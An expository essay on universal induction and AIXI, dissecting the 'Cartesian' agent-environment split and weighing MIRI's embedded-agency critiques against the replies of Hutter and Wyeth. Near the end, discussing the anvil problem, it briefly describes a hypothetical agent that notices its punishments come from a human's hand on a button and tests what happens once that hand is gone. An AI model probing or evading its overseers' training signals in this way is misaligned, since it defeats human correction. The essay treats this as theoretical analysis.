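# Universal Induction and AIXI Without a Cartesian Split Between Agent and Environment

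## Universal induction, AIXI and four senses of the agent-environment split

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Given only the beginning of a sequence of data, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation by averaging the forecasts of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extends the theory to an agent that acts. The agent uses the same kind of weighted average to forecast what would follow each of its possible actions, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either of them exactly, but they serve as ideals for comparison with real methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses AIXI as the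 upper bound of a formal measure of machine intelligence.

AIXI's definition separates the agent from its environment. Writers have called such an agent dualistic, decoupled or Cartesian (after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances). These terms cover several distinct features of the mathematics, and a theory could drop one feature while keeping the rest. We need the definitions to tell these features apart.

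### Prediction with a mixture of programs

Take a predictor for sequences of 0s and 1s that has only three hypotheses: the data come from a fair coin, the data are all 1s, or the data alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Suppose that the shortest descriptions of these hypotheses in some programming language are one, two and three bits long. The length of a thing's shortest description is its Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, and universal induction gives each hypothesis the prior weight $2^{-K}$. The weights here are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (They add up to less than one, which does no harm.)

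Every symbol in the data is a 1. Each hypothesis's entry in the table is its prior weight times the probability it assigns to the data so far. The mixture is the sum of the three entries.

| Data so far | Fair coin | All 1s | Alternating | Mixture | Forecast that the next symbol is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 0.60 |
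| 11 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 0.83 |
| 111 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/16 | 0.90 |
| 1111 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0 | 9/32 | 0.94 |

The forecast that the next symbol is a 1 is the mixture's value for the sequence extended by a 1, divided by its value for the sequence so far. The forecast dips after the first 1 because that symbol makes the alternating hypothesis more probable, and that hypothesis predicts a 0 next. The second 1 refutes it. From then on, the coin's entry halves with each 1 while the entry for "all 1s" stays the same, and after ten 1s the forecast is about 0.999. A hypothesis's entry divided by the mixture's value is its posterior probability, so this is ordinary Bayesian updating with a particular choice of prior.

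Solomonoff's mixture works in the same way with an infinite list of hypotheses:

$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here $x$ is a finite string and $\nu(x)$ is the probability, under hypothesis $\nu$, that the data begin with $x$. The sum runs over all *lower semicomputable semimeasures*.

The natural choice, a list of all computable probability distributions, is unavailable because no algorithm can produce it, as Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. A program that generates a proper distribution over endless sequences must print forever, and no general test can tell which programs do. The list is therefore widened to include programs that may stop printing. For example, a program might print a 1 and then toss a coin, continuing on heads and looping forever without printing on tails. The string "1" then has probability one, but the probabilities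 of "10" and "11" add up to only one half. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may lose mass in this way, so that $\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, interpret the missing half as the probability that the sequence ends there.

A number is "lower semicomputable" if a program can approximate it from below. The program adds up probability mass as output appears, so its total can only rise. The total approaches the right value, but we never learn how far it still has to rise.

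Another way to build the same object is to feed a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, coin tosses in place of a program. $M(x)$ is then the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$. A program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs dominate here too, even though nobody added a preference for simplicity by hand. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the priors built this way and the universal mixtures form the same class. For a fixed machine, the coin-toss prior and the mixture agree up to a constant factor. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) starts from the weighted mixture as the standard definition. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), connects the construction with Ockham's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation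 that fits. The construction's only free parameter is the choice of universal machine.

### Why the forecasts converge

The guarantee behind universal induction comes from a property that is almost trivial to prove. Suppose that the data really come from some process $\mu$ on the list. One of the terms in the sum is then $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, and none of the others is negative, so for every string $x$

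$$\xi_U(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

The mixture *dominates* the true process $\mu$, meaning that it gives any data sequence, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives it. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter describes this inequality as the central ingredient of the convergence proof.

The table shows why it is enough. If the true sequence is all 1s, the probability in the mixture column never falls below 1/4. That probability is the product of the forecasts made along the way, and fourteen forecasts of 0.9 or lower would push it under 1/4 (0.9 to the fourteenth power is about 0.23). So at most thirteen forecasts can be that low, however long the sequence runs. The same argument works for 0.99 or any other figure below one, with a different limit in place of thirteen, so the forecasts must approach certainty. The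 predictor's total surprise over the infinite sequence is at most two bits, the length of the description of "all 1s".

For processes with real chance in them the argument takes more work, and the result has the same form. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives Solomonoff's theorem for binary data as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\xi_U(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + \text{constant},$$

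where $x_{<t}$ stands for the data before time $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ for the average over what the true process might produce. An infinite sum of squared errors with a finite total leaves room for only a finite amount of error, so the gap between forecast and truth goes to zero with probability one. Learning is also fast. If a forecaster who knew $\mu$ would make $E$ mistakes, the universal predictor makes at most about $E$ plus a multiple of $\sqrt{E}$, according to the bound that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite.

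These theorems require only that the process generating the data have positive weight in the prior, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of truth. The future need not resemble the past statistically, and successive observations need not be independent. Such a large class is attractive because adding hypotheses to the mixture weakens the assumption that the true one is among them.

### Adding an agent

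An agent lives through a series of cycles. In cycle $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The alternating record of actions and percepts is the history. To forecast percepts, the agent needs hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, and for these Hutter uses *chronological semimeasures*, written

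$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The notation stands for the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if someone supplies the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. "Chronological" means that a percept cannot depend on actions that come later. AIXI's mixture has the same form as Solomonoff's, with the sum now over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures:

$$\xi^{AI}(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

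Leike and Hutter warn that, despite the look of the double-bar notation, an environment is "not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts". For example, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses an environment that returns the agent's action, a single bit, as its reward. This environment assigns probability one to reward 1 if the action is 1, and probability one to reward 0 if the action is 0. If these were probabilities of whole histories, "action 1, reward 1" and "action 0, reward 0" would each have probability one, for a total of two. The total exceeds one because the environment assigns probabilities only to rewards given actions, not to the actions themselves.

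Learning follows the same pattern, in that only percepts count as evidence. Suppose the mixture contains the copier, with weight 1/4, and a second environment, with weight 1/2, that ignores the agent and gives a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss. When the agent sends a 1, both weights stay the same, because neither hypothesis assigns a probability to the agent's action. The agent then receives a reward of 1. The copier had given this reward probability 1 and the coin environment had given it 1/2, so the copier's weight stays at 1/4 and the coin environment's weight drops to 1/4. A mixture that also predicted actions would have changed its weights when the agent sent the 1 as well.

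What remains is the choice of action. In Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the whole agent fits on one line. With $e_i$ for the observation and reward of cycle $i$, and with a separate symbol $w$ for the total weight of the programs that fit a history, the rule for choosing the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\, w(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}),$$

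where

$$w(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from $w$ outwards:

- $U$ is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine, and $q$ is a program that plays the part of an environment by reading actions and printing percepts.
- The sum in $w$ collects every $q$ that would answer the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits counts for $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Everything before cycle $k$ is the agent's real past, so a program that would have printed a different past has dropped out. This is all the learning there is. The sum matches the mixture $\xi^{AI}$ up to a constant factor.
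- The square bracket is the reward still to come, from the present cycle $k$ to the end of the agent's lifetime, $m$.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs follow the order of time. The agent must pick $a_k$ before it sees $e_k$, but it will know $e_k$ when it picks the next action. Each sum averages over what the environment may do, and each maximum takes the best of what the agent may do. Hutter compares the procedure to minimax search in games.
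- The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action itself.

When the two toy environments have equal weight and one cycle is left, sending a 1 earns 1 from the copier and 1/2 on average from the coin, for an expected reward of 0.75. Sending a 0 has an expected reward of 0.25, so the agent sends a 1. To compare the two actions, the agent had to calculate what each environment would return for an action it then did not take. It could do this because an environment in this framework is a function of whatever actions it receives.

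Future actions occur in the formula only as input to $U$ and under a maximum, while future percepts occur under a sum, with a probability attached. No term gives the probability that the agent will take a particular action. Hutter's 2003 exposition underlines the arguments that have probabilities, and never underlines the actions, which are "always conditions". The actions are therefore "pure spectators" in the convergence proof, and the forecasts of percepts converge to the truth much as they did for plain sequences.

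Good forecasts along the path the agent actually takes do not ensure good forecasts about the actions it never tries. Hutter explicitly states that convergence of the mixture is not enough to make AIXI act like an agent that knows the true environment.

### Four things that "the split" can mean

*Fixed channels* (sense 1) are the most visible feature of the split. Hutter draws the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, $p$ and $q$, joined by two tapes. $p$ writes actions on one tape for $q$ to read, and $q$ writes percepts on the other for $p$ to read. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other cannot read or alter. The channels are also typed, so an action slot always holds an action from a set specified in advance, and a percept slot always holds a percept. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this arrangement with Alexei, who is playing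 a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach into Alexei's head. The corresponding assumption for AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter put it, is that no event in the environment overwrites the policy.

AIXI's *actions are chosen, not predicted* (sense 2), as the maximum sign and the double bar in its definition indicate. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Emmy's choice of action is "just another fact about the environment", like tomorrow's weather, and a complete model of her world would include it. AIXI's hypotheses specify what would follow each action, but not which action AIXI will take.

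Senses 1 and 2 arise only when an agent acts. A pure predictor sends nothing back to the world, so the theory has no action channel to fix and no choice to leave open.

The third feature, which already partly involves pure prediction, is that the agent's *own computation lies outside its hypothesis class* (sense 3). AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, but is itself harder to compute than they are. Leike and Hutter proved that it is not even limit computable, so no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on its actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI therefore doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. In such a world the convergence theorem does not apply, because the grain of truth condition fails.

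Solomonoff's predictor is in a milder version of this position. The mixture $\xi_U$ is lower semicomputable, so it appears on its own list of hypotheses. Each forecast, however, is a ratio of two mixture values. A program can approximate both values from below, but as they rise, their ratio can go up or down. As Kusum notes, the forecasts are therefore in general only limit computable, meaning that the approximations converge but at no known rate. Suppose the predictor's forecasts feed back into its data, so that the next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely. Each symbol then gets a forecast of at most one half, and the mixture's probability for the data shrinks toward zero. By dominance, no computable process can have produced this sequence. The predictor therefore cannot learn a world that contains it and reacts to it in this way, even though no agent has acted.

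Finally, *the theory models one observer's stream of data* (sense 4). This is true of universal induction from its first definition. The string $x$ records what arrived at one place, in one order, in one alphabet, and a hypothesis gains weight by assigning that record a high probability. If a planet or a galaxy lies behind the record, it affects the mixture only through the program that prints the data. The same is true of AIXI, with percepts in place of symbols. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, explicitly separates an observer's subjective experience from the objectively existing universe, and describes a deterministic physical model, together with its initial conditions, as a compact representation of an observation string. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) makes a related point about AIXI, that universal induction is about the agent's knowledge of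 the environment and presupposes the environment itself.

The split can be present in some of the four senses and absent in others. Pure prediction has a single stream and no action channel. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, but its real behaviour still falls outside the hypotheses it mixes, so the split remains in sense 3 despite the change in sense 2.

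### The subject-object split

An older and wider distinction, between a subject and its objects, lies behind the Cartesian split. Here, the subject is the standpoint from which predictions and choices are made, and the objects make up the world they are about. AIXI has both splits, so they are easy to confuse, but separating two machines does not by itself create a subject. Hutter remarks on the "nice symmetry" between agent and environment in the two-tape picture, where each reads what the other writes and their names could be swapped. Rewards partly break the symmetry, because only one of the machines is supposed to collect them. The rest of the asymmetry comes from the planning formula, which takes a weighted sum over environments $q$ because the environment is unknown, and a maximum over actions because the agent chooses them.

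The subject-object split therefore connects with senses 2 and 4. Sense 4 concerns the subject as a knower, because the theory treats all evidence as the contents of one stream and the observer as the place where that stream arrives. Sense 2 concerns the subject as a chooser, because the theory assigns probabilities to everything that may happen to the agent but none to what the agent will do. Fixed channels and the agent's computing power are more like facts about machinery. One could in principle redraw a channel or enlarge a hypothesis class without saying anything about whose data the theory predicts or whose decision it computes. Sense 4 can also occur without sense 2, since Solomonoff's predictor makes no decisions but still bases its forecasts on one particular string.

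## The case that the split is a defect

The sharpest criticism of AIXI's split came from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. They accepted the convergence theorems but argued that a real reasoner is a physical thing inside the world it reasons about, and that universal induction would be the wrong ideal for such a reasoner even if it had unlimited computing power.

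### A reasoner that predicts colours

Rob Bensinger described the problem under the name *naturalized induction* in a series of posts in 2013 and 2014, drawing on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) argues that the leading models of induction give a reasoner no way to regard its own computation as something that happens in the world.

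The post's example is an imaginary reasoner, Cai, who receives the colours cyan, yellow and magenta in the order CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY and has to predict the next four. Cai supposes that it is the black tile in the middle of a grid of nine tiles, each white, black or grey, which change according to fixed local laws. It reads each group of four colours as a report on the tiles to its south, west, north and east, with cyan standing for black, yellow for white and magenta for grey.

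At least two hypotheses fit the data. Hypothesis A applies this colour code without exception, but needs complicated physics. Under its rules, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. Hypothesis B keeps only the swapping rule but makes Cai's senses more complicated, so that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

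The table shows each set of rules applied step by step. It lists the grid's rows from top to bottom, with W, B and G for white, black and grey.

| Moment | Colours received | Grid under A | Grid under B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | CYYM | WWW / WBG / BBB | WWW / WBG / BBB |
| 2 | CYYY | WWG / WBW / BBB | WWG / WBW / BBB |
| 3 | CYCM | WBW / WBG / BBB | WGW / WBG / BBB |
| 4 | CYYY | WWG / WBW / BBB | GWG / WBW / BBB |
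| 5 | A predicts CYCM, B predicts CMCM | WBW / WBG / BBB | WGW / GBG / BBB |

At moment 3, Cai sees cyan to the north. Under hypothesis A, a black tile has appeared there, and under hypothesis B, the tile there is grey and Cai misperceives it. Both fit everything Cai has seen so far, but they predict different observations next.

Bensinger uses the term *bridge hypothesis* for a rule that links a modelled world to the reasoner's data, and that the reasoner holds with some probability and can revise. A has a simpler bridge than B but more complex physics, so a prior has to penalize complexity in both. If it doesn't penalize complicated bridges, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If it allows only the simplest bridges, the modelled world contains only objects shaped exactly like the reasoner's sensations.

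Solomonoff's predictor can handle everything so far. A program can simulate the grid and then translate tiles into colours, and its length includes both the physics and the bridge. A and B are both such programs. The black tile is the difficulty, because a single tile cannot carry out Cai's reasoning. Either the reasoning happens somewhere outside the grid or the world is much more complicated than Cai thinks. To find out which, Cai would need a second kind of bridge, from its experiences to its own hardware. It might suppose, for example, that a 1 it notices by introspection is a positive voltage in some transistor. Introspection would then count as evidence about the world. Cai could infer from a reading of how much memory it is using that the universe contains a copy of Cai with at least that much memory.

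One could instead build in the link as a *bridge axiom*, with no uncertainty. Bensinger objects that an AI's designers are not certain how its perceptual states arise from physics, and that the hardware may change.

*The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a later post in the series, argues that AIXI has exactly such an axiom, because it identifies each experience with a symbol that an environment program prints. AIXI can entertain any computable story about where the symbols come from, but has no range of hypotheses about what it is itself. The post is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests a scanner that passes over AIXI's transistors and feeds their states into its percepts, so that it would learn about its hardware as it learns about anything else. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner and would still plan as if its later actions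 were bound to follow from its present memories, whatever happened to the chip that stores them. (Yudkowsky's "anvil problem", in which AIXI drops an anvil on itself to see what happens, is the best-known illustration.)

Xia then points out that a naturalistic world-model is presumably computable, so AIXI will give it more weight if it predicts better than its rivals. Bensinger replies that for every such program there are simpler ones that agree with it about the past but then predict something non-naturalistic. This reply seems too strong. By dominance, a correct computable hypothesis overtakes its simpler rivals once they start to mispredict, and the total added surprise is bounded. Bensinger's argument does hold when the evidence comes too late to be of use, for instance because the first test destroys the reasoner.

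Xia's last objection is that "let's be more naturalistic" is a slogan, not an algorithm, and that nobody has shown that a prior over simple universes and simple bridges would do any better. Bensinger grants that this is "a completely reasonable worry". He is optimistic because humans do not usually make AIXI's mistakes about their own bodies.

### What a solution would have to score

Soares's MIRI technical report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) tries to specify the problems that the missing algorithm would solve. They are a problem of induction, in which an agent must infer from its sensory data which universe computes it, and a problem of interaction, in which the agent must achieve goals in that universe.

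A well-posed induction problem needs a set of possible environments, a way to score a predictor on each of them, and a weighting over the set. Solomonoff's problem has all three. The environments are Turing machines that print bits, and the weights favour machines with short descriptions. If machine $M$ prints the bit $M_t$ at time $t$, and predictor $A$ had given probability $A_t$ to a 1, then the predictor's score on that machine and its overall score are

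$$S_M(A) = \sum_{t} \big[M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t)\big], \qquad SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\ell(M)}\, S_M(A),$$

where $\ell(M)$ is the length of the machine's description. Each forecast adds the logarithm of the probability that $A$ gave to the bit that actually came, so a perfect predictor scores zero and confident mistakes are expensive. Solomonoff induction is the idealised solution to this problem.

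With the predictor inside the environment, Soares finds all three parts unsettled:

- **Environments.** Almost no Turing machine contains a given algorithm, so it would be strange to test the algorithm on all of them. Restricting the set to machines that do "embed" it requires a definition of embedding, and intuitions about this have resisted formal treatment. The set must also contain the real universe, whose physics may yet surprise us as it surprised the Newtonians.
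- **Score.** An embedded predictor can build new sensors, or change its surroundings to make them easier to predict. It is unclear whether either should earn credit. The environment can also alter the predictor's internals, and the boundary between the two can shift over time.
- **Weighting.** Simplicity is easy to define for programs and may be much harder to define for "possible realities".

Solomonoff's solution doesn't carry over, because it depends on the predictor being larger than any world it considers. Scaling everything down doesn't help either. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only machines with descriptions shorter than $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per turn. Running all of these candidates takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn. The world that runs the predictor must therefore take more than $t$ steps as well, so it is not among the candidates, and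 the predictor assigns, in Soares's phrase, "zero probability to its own existence".

The argument is sound, but such a predictor need not forecast badly. Demski and Garrabrant, who share Soares's outlook, explain that dominance holds for every hypothesis in the mixture, true or false, so we can treat each one as a competing expert. For example, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of an expert with a prior weight of 1/1000 by at most about ten bits, whatever the data. On this reading, AIXI requires only that its competitors are computable, not that the world is.

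The bound covers only predictive loss. Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the prior gives the true process no weight, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be miscalibrated, and the agent can be badly wrong about hidden variables and causal structure. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is in the class. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't know whether AIXI does well without that assumption.

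### One prize or ten

For the problem of interaction, Soares describes a game in which the agent's own thinking affects the result. It is called Heating Up and goes as follows:

1. An agent faces a box of ten prizes, designed to give each agent only one.
2. The action P takes a single prize.
3. The action X cracks the box open and takes all ten. To work out how, the agent has to reverse a hash (a function that is easy to compute forwards and very expensive to undo).
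4. The box contains a thermometer. If too much heat comes from the agent, the box destroys itself and the prizes.

An agent that overheats gets nothing, whichever action it takes. One that stays cool gets 1 for P and 10 for X. In Hutter's framework the environment is a machine that reads only the agent's actions, in this case P or X. Suppose one agent has the answer to the hash stored in memory and another finds it by brute force. Both send X, so the environment machine has to respond to both in the same way, but the thermometer would give different readings for them. Soares concludes that no choice of environment and agent in the framework can represent the game. Whether a clever agent could find X without getting too hot depends on its hardware, which the framework leaves out.

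Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this "example is not very good". An approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn what accompanies them in the environment, including heat. Without that control, the problem is rather unfair to the approximation, but it can still predict that it will heat up if it has some experience of similar situations. Wyeth adds that the details depend on what we count as part of the approximation.

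Wyeth's reply works if starting the search counts as an action. The history then records "ran the search" followed by a rise in temperature, and an ordinary environment program can represent the connection between them. Soares is still right about an agent whose only outputs are P and X. But a modeller can remove this failure by moving the boundary inwards. The game therefore shows that a badly placed boundary hides something important, but not that every boundary does. Wyeth proposes a stronger version of the game, in which overheating makes the hardware carry out actions that the agent did not choose.

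Soares's report raises another problem, which remains wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. AIXI's rewards arrive in its percepts, but most goals are about something other than percepts. Soares gives the example of an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Its score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Hutter's framework supplies a program and a history of actions and percepts. To apply the score, someone must find the atoms in the program's internal representation, which may be based on quantum mechanics and contain nothing that exactly matches "atom". Soares calls this problem ontology identification and leaves it open.

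### The embedded agent

In their 2019 survey, Demski and Garrabrant trace these difficulties to four features of an agent like Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. They sort the resulting problems into four groups. Two of these, embedded world-models and decision theory, bear on induction. The others are robust delegation (making a more capable successor that keeps one's goals) and subsystem alignment (keeping one's own parts from working towards other ends), which have little to do with induction as such.

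Self-reference can make an accurate world-model impossible when the model is part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate, however clever the mapmaker. A predictor faces the same problem in a world where each bit contradicts its forecast. Size causes a separate problem, since a small agent might know the exact laws of its universe but be unable to work out what they imply. It then cannot tell how much credit a hypothesis deserves for an observation, so it cannot complete a Bayesian update.

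The survey also returns with some doubt to bridge hypotheses, in which a naturalized reasoner might hold its introspective knowledge, its theories of the universe and a bridge between them as three separate things. Demski and Garrabrant question whether this is the right structure, remarking that it is not how we imagine babies learning. They also note Thomas Nagel's point that such theories are "views from nowhere", each describing a world as if from outside. Bensinger's proposal would let the reasoner learn where its own data and computations sit in the world, but it keeps the subject-object split because a bridge hypothesis treats data and world as separate things to be connected.

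In decision theory, trouble starts when the agent can predict its own action. Suppose it is certain that it will not do $A$. The usual way to evaluate $A$ is to compute the probability of each outcome $B$ given $A$, but now

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

A version that uses logical proofs behaves even worse. An agent can take \$5 or \$10. It looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$", with $x$ larger than $y$. If it finds one it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, it takes the \$5. One such statement is "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If this were provable, the agent would find a proof and take the 5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because an "if" statement with a false condition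 counts as true in logic. So the statement is true if it is provable, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the \$5.

AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its actions as inputs and doesn't predict which one it will take. The example therefore counts against one way of removing the split, which is to let the agent predict its own action and reason from that prediction. Demski and Garrabrant concede that the right answer looks obvious only from outside. To ask which agent would do well in a problem, we must already have divided the world into an agent and the rest, with an agent-shaped hole in it, "which is most of the work". They still want an account of what deciding is for an agent inside the world, because real agents evidently do it.

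### Arguments and demands

Sorted by the four senses of the split, the complaints have very different standing.

| Complaint | Sense of the split | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The environment sees the action and misses the heat of choosing it | 1, fixed channels | Argument, but a different boundary answers this instance |
| An agent that predicts its action may be unable to evaluate the others | 2, actions chosen and not predicted | Argument against a simple repair, and a demand for a theory of counterfactuals |
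| A bounded predictor rules out the world that runs it | 3, own computation outside the hypothesis class | Argument, with limited cost for prediction and unknown cost for action |
| Experience equals program output, by axiom | 3 and 4 | Argument that some hypotheses about oneself are missing, and a demand for a better prior |
| A score over percepts cannot express goals about diamond | 4, one observer's stream | Argument against percept-based reward, and a demand for a way to find diamond in a program |
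| Nobody can say which environments, score and weights suit an embedded predictor | 1, 3 and 4 | Demand |

The arguments are strongest in sense 3, where they concern what a hypothesis class contains and a proof can settle them. In sense 2, the critics' own example partly supports AIXI's arrangement. The demands are harder to weigh because no existing theory meets them. Wyeth calls this "a very high bar" because a rigorous theory of embedded agency that included limits on computing would amount to a theory of how to design superintelligent AI. AIXI's failure to meet that standard is weaker evidence of a defect than a single situation in which AIXI, with all its computing power, predictably goes wrong and some other agent doesn't.

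## The case that the split is a harmless modelling choice

AIXI's defenders agree with its critics that AIXI has no hypothesis about its own computation and that its formula takes its future choices for granted, but they doubt that this does much harm to its learning or behaviour. They also point out that treating actions as inputs provides a guarantee that is hard to get any other way.

### Learning, whoever chooses the actions

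Hutter's mixture dominates every environment on its list for every sequence of actions. Suppose the environment that copies the agent's action into the reward has a weight of 1/4. Whatever the actions are, this environment gives the resulting rewards probability one, so the mixture gives them at least 1/4. By the same arithmetic as for a string of 1s, the mixture can assign the actual next reward a probability of 0.9 or lower at most thirteen times. This limit holds whether a human operator, a coin toss or an opponent trying to confuse the agent determines the actions.

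A mixture over whole histories lacks this protection, because it treats the agent's actions as evidence. Suppose it contains two hypotheses with equal weight. Under the first, the actions are coin tosses and the reward copies the action. Under the second, the action is always 1 and the reward is a coin toss. The agent sends ten 1s and receives ten rewards of 1. The first hypothesis gave the actions a probability of 1/1024 and the rewards a probability of one, and the second did the reverse, so their weights are still equal. When the agent sends another 1, the second hypothesis has twice the weight of the first, and the mixture's forecast for a reward of 1 is only 2/3. If the mixture ignored the probabilities of actions, the forecast would be above 0.999.

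A universal mixture would also contain the hypothesis that the action is always 1 and the reward copies it, and this hypothesis would soon receive most of the weight. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that some action sequences keep even a universal mixture from settling on the copying rule. They conclude that Hutter was justified in inventing a separate mixture for environments because it is so hard to prove anything about an agent that uses a universal mixture of this kind.

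This argument rests on what people can prove, and doesn't show that the separate mixture makes for better behaviour. The troublesome sequences are adversarial, and an agent that predicts its own actions may never produce them. The critics' proofs also have a gap. When Wyeth and Hutter's paper came out in May 2025, Wyeth explained that the work began with a search for "a solid formal proof" that a dualistic agent can't work as an embedded one, but the search had found none.

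### The anvil

Yudkowsky made the best-known prediction of failure. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes him as saying that AIXI and AIXItl (a computable variant that considers only programs of limited length and running time) will eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens.

The argument starts from AIXI's planning formula, which takes a maximum over every future action. AIXI therefore evaluates its plans as if it will keep picking the best action until the end of its lifetime. An environment program can change the percepts AIXI receives, but it can't change this maximization. The formula therefore treats the crushing of AIXI's computer like any other event in the interaction. If a hypothesis with enough weight predicts a large reward afterwards, dropping an anvil on the computer is ordinary exploration.

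The premise about the formula is correct, but it doesn't imply that AIXI would let an anvil destroy it. AIXI's mixture contains environments in which, once the anvil has fallen, every observation is blank and every reward is zero whatever the agent does. For planning purposes, this is equivalent to death. The mixture also contains programs that stop printing. AIXI can therefore expect the consequences of its destruction without any concept of being destroyed, but would it give these hypotheses enough weight in time? Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that it would not, because every punishment in the agent's past has eventually ended, so the simplest program that fits this past is unlikely to predict zero reward forever after a jump off a cliff.

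Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted in conversation that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. For most of history, people believed in a soul separate from the body, and they mostly got along fine. An obvious objection is that people also feel pain. Wyeth agrees that evolution must have solved the problem somehow, and sees no reason why engineers couldn't do the same, for example by lowering the reward a little as the anvil goes up. Xia, in Bensinger's dialogue, adds that an agent this good at prediction would anticipate a ninth danger after experiencing eight that hurt more the closer they came.

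Bensinger has three answers to this:

- The agent learns what its trainers consider deadly, which is not the same as what is deadly. It may correctly predict that they will overlook an exotic threat, and then it has no reason to avoid it.
- Small punishments on the way to the cliff don't rule out a heap of reward at the bottom. To outweigh that possibility, the expected punishment may have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn.
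- The agent will notice that the punishments come from a hand on a button, and will test what happens when the hand is gone.

The last of these seems the most damaging, because a better learner would see through the training sooner. Pain signals from sensors in the robot's own body would avoid this problem, since they don't depend on anyone watching, but they wouldn't help against a danger that gives no warning.

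### Learning from partial damage

Wyeth has a more ambitious reply, in which AIXI learns from minor injuries that physical events can interfere with its actions. This reply depends on a distinction that most discussions of the anvil skip. A history is *on-policy* if the agent's own rule would have produced it, and *off-policy* if it contains an action the agent would not have chosen. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward determines what it does on-policy, but its off-policy behaviour has to be specified separately.

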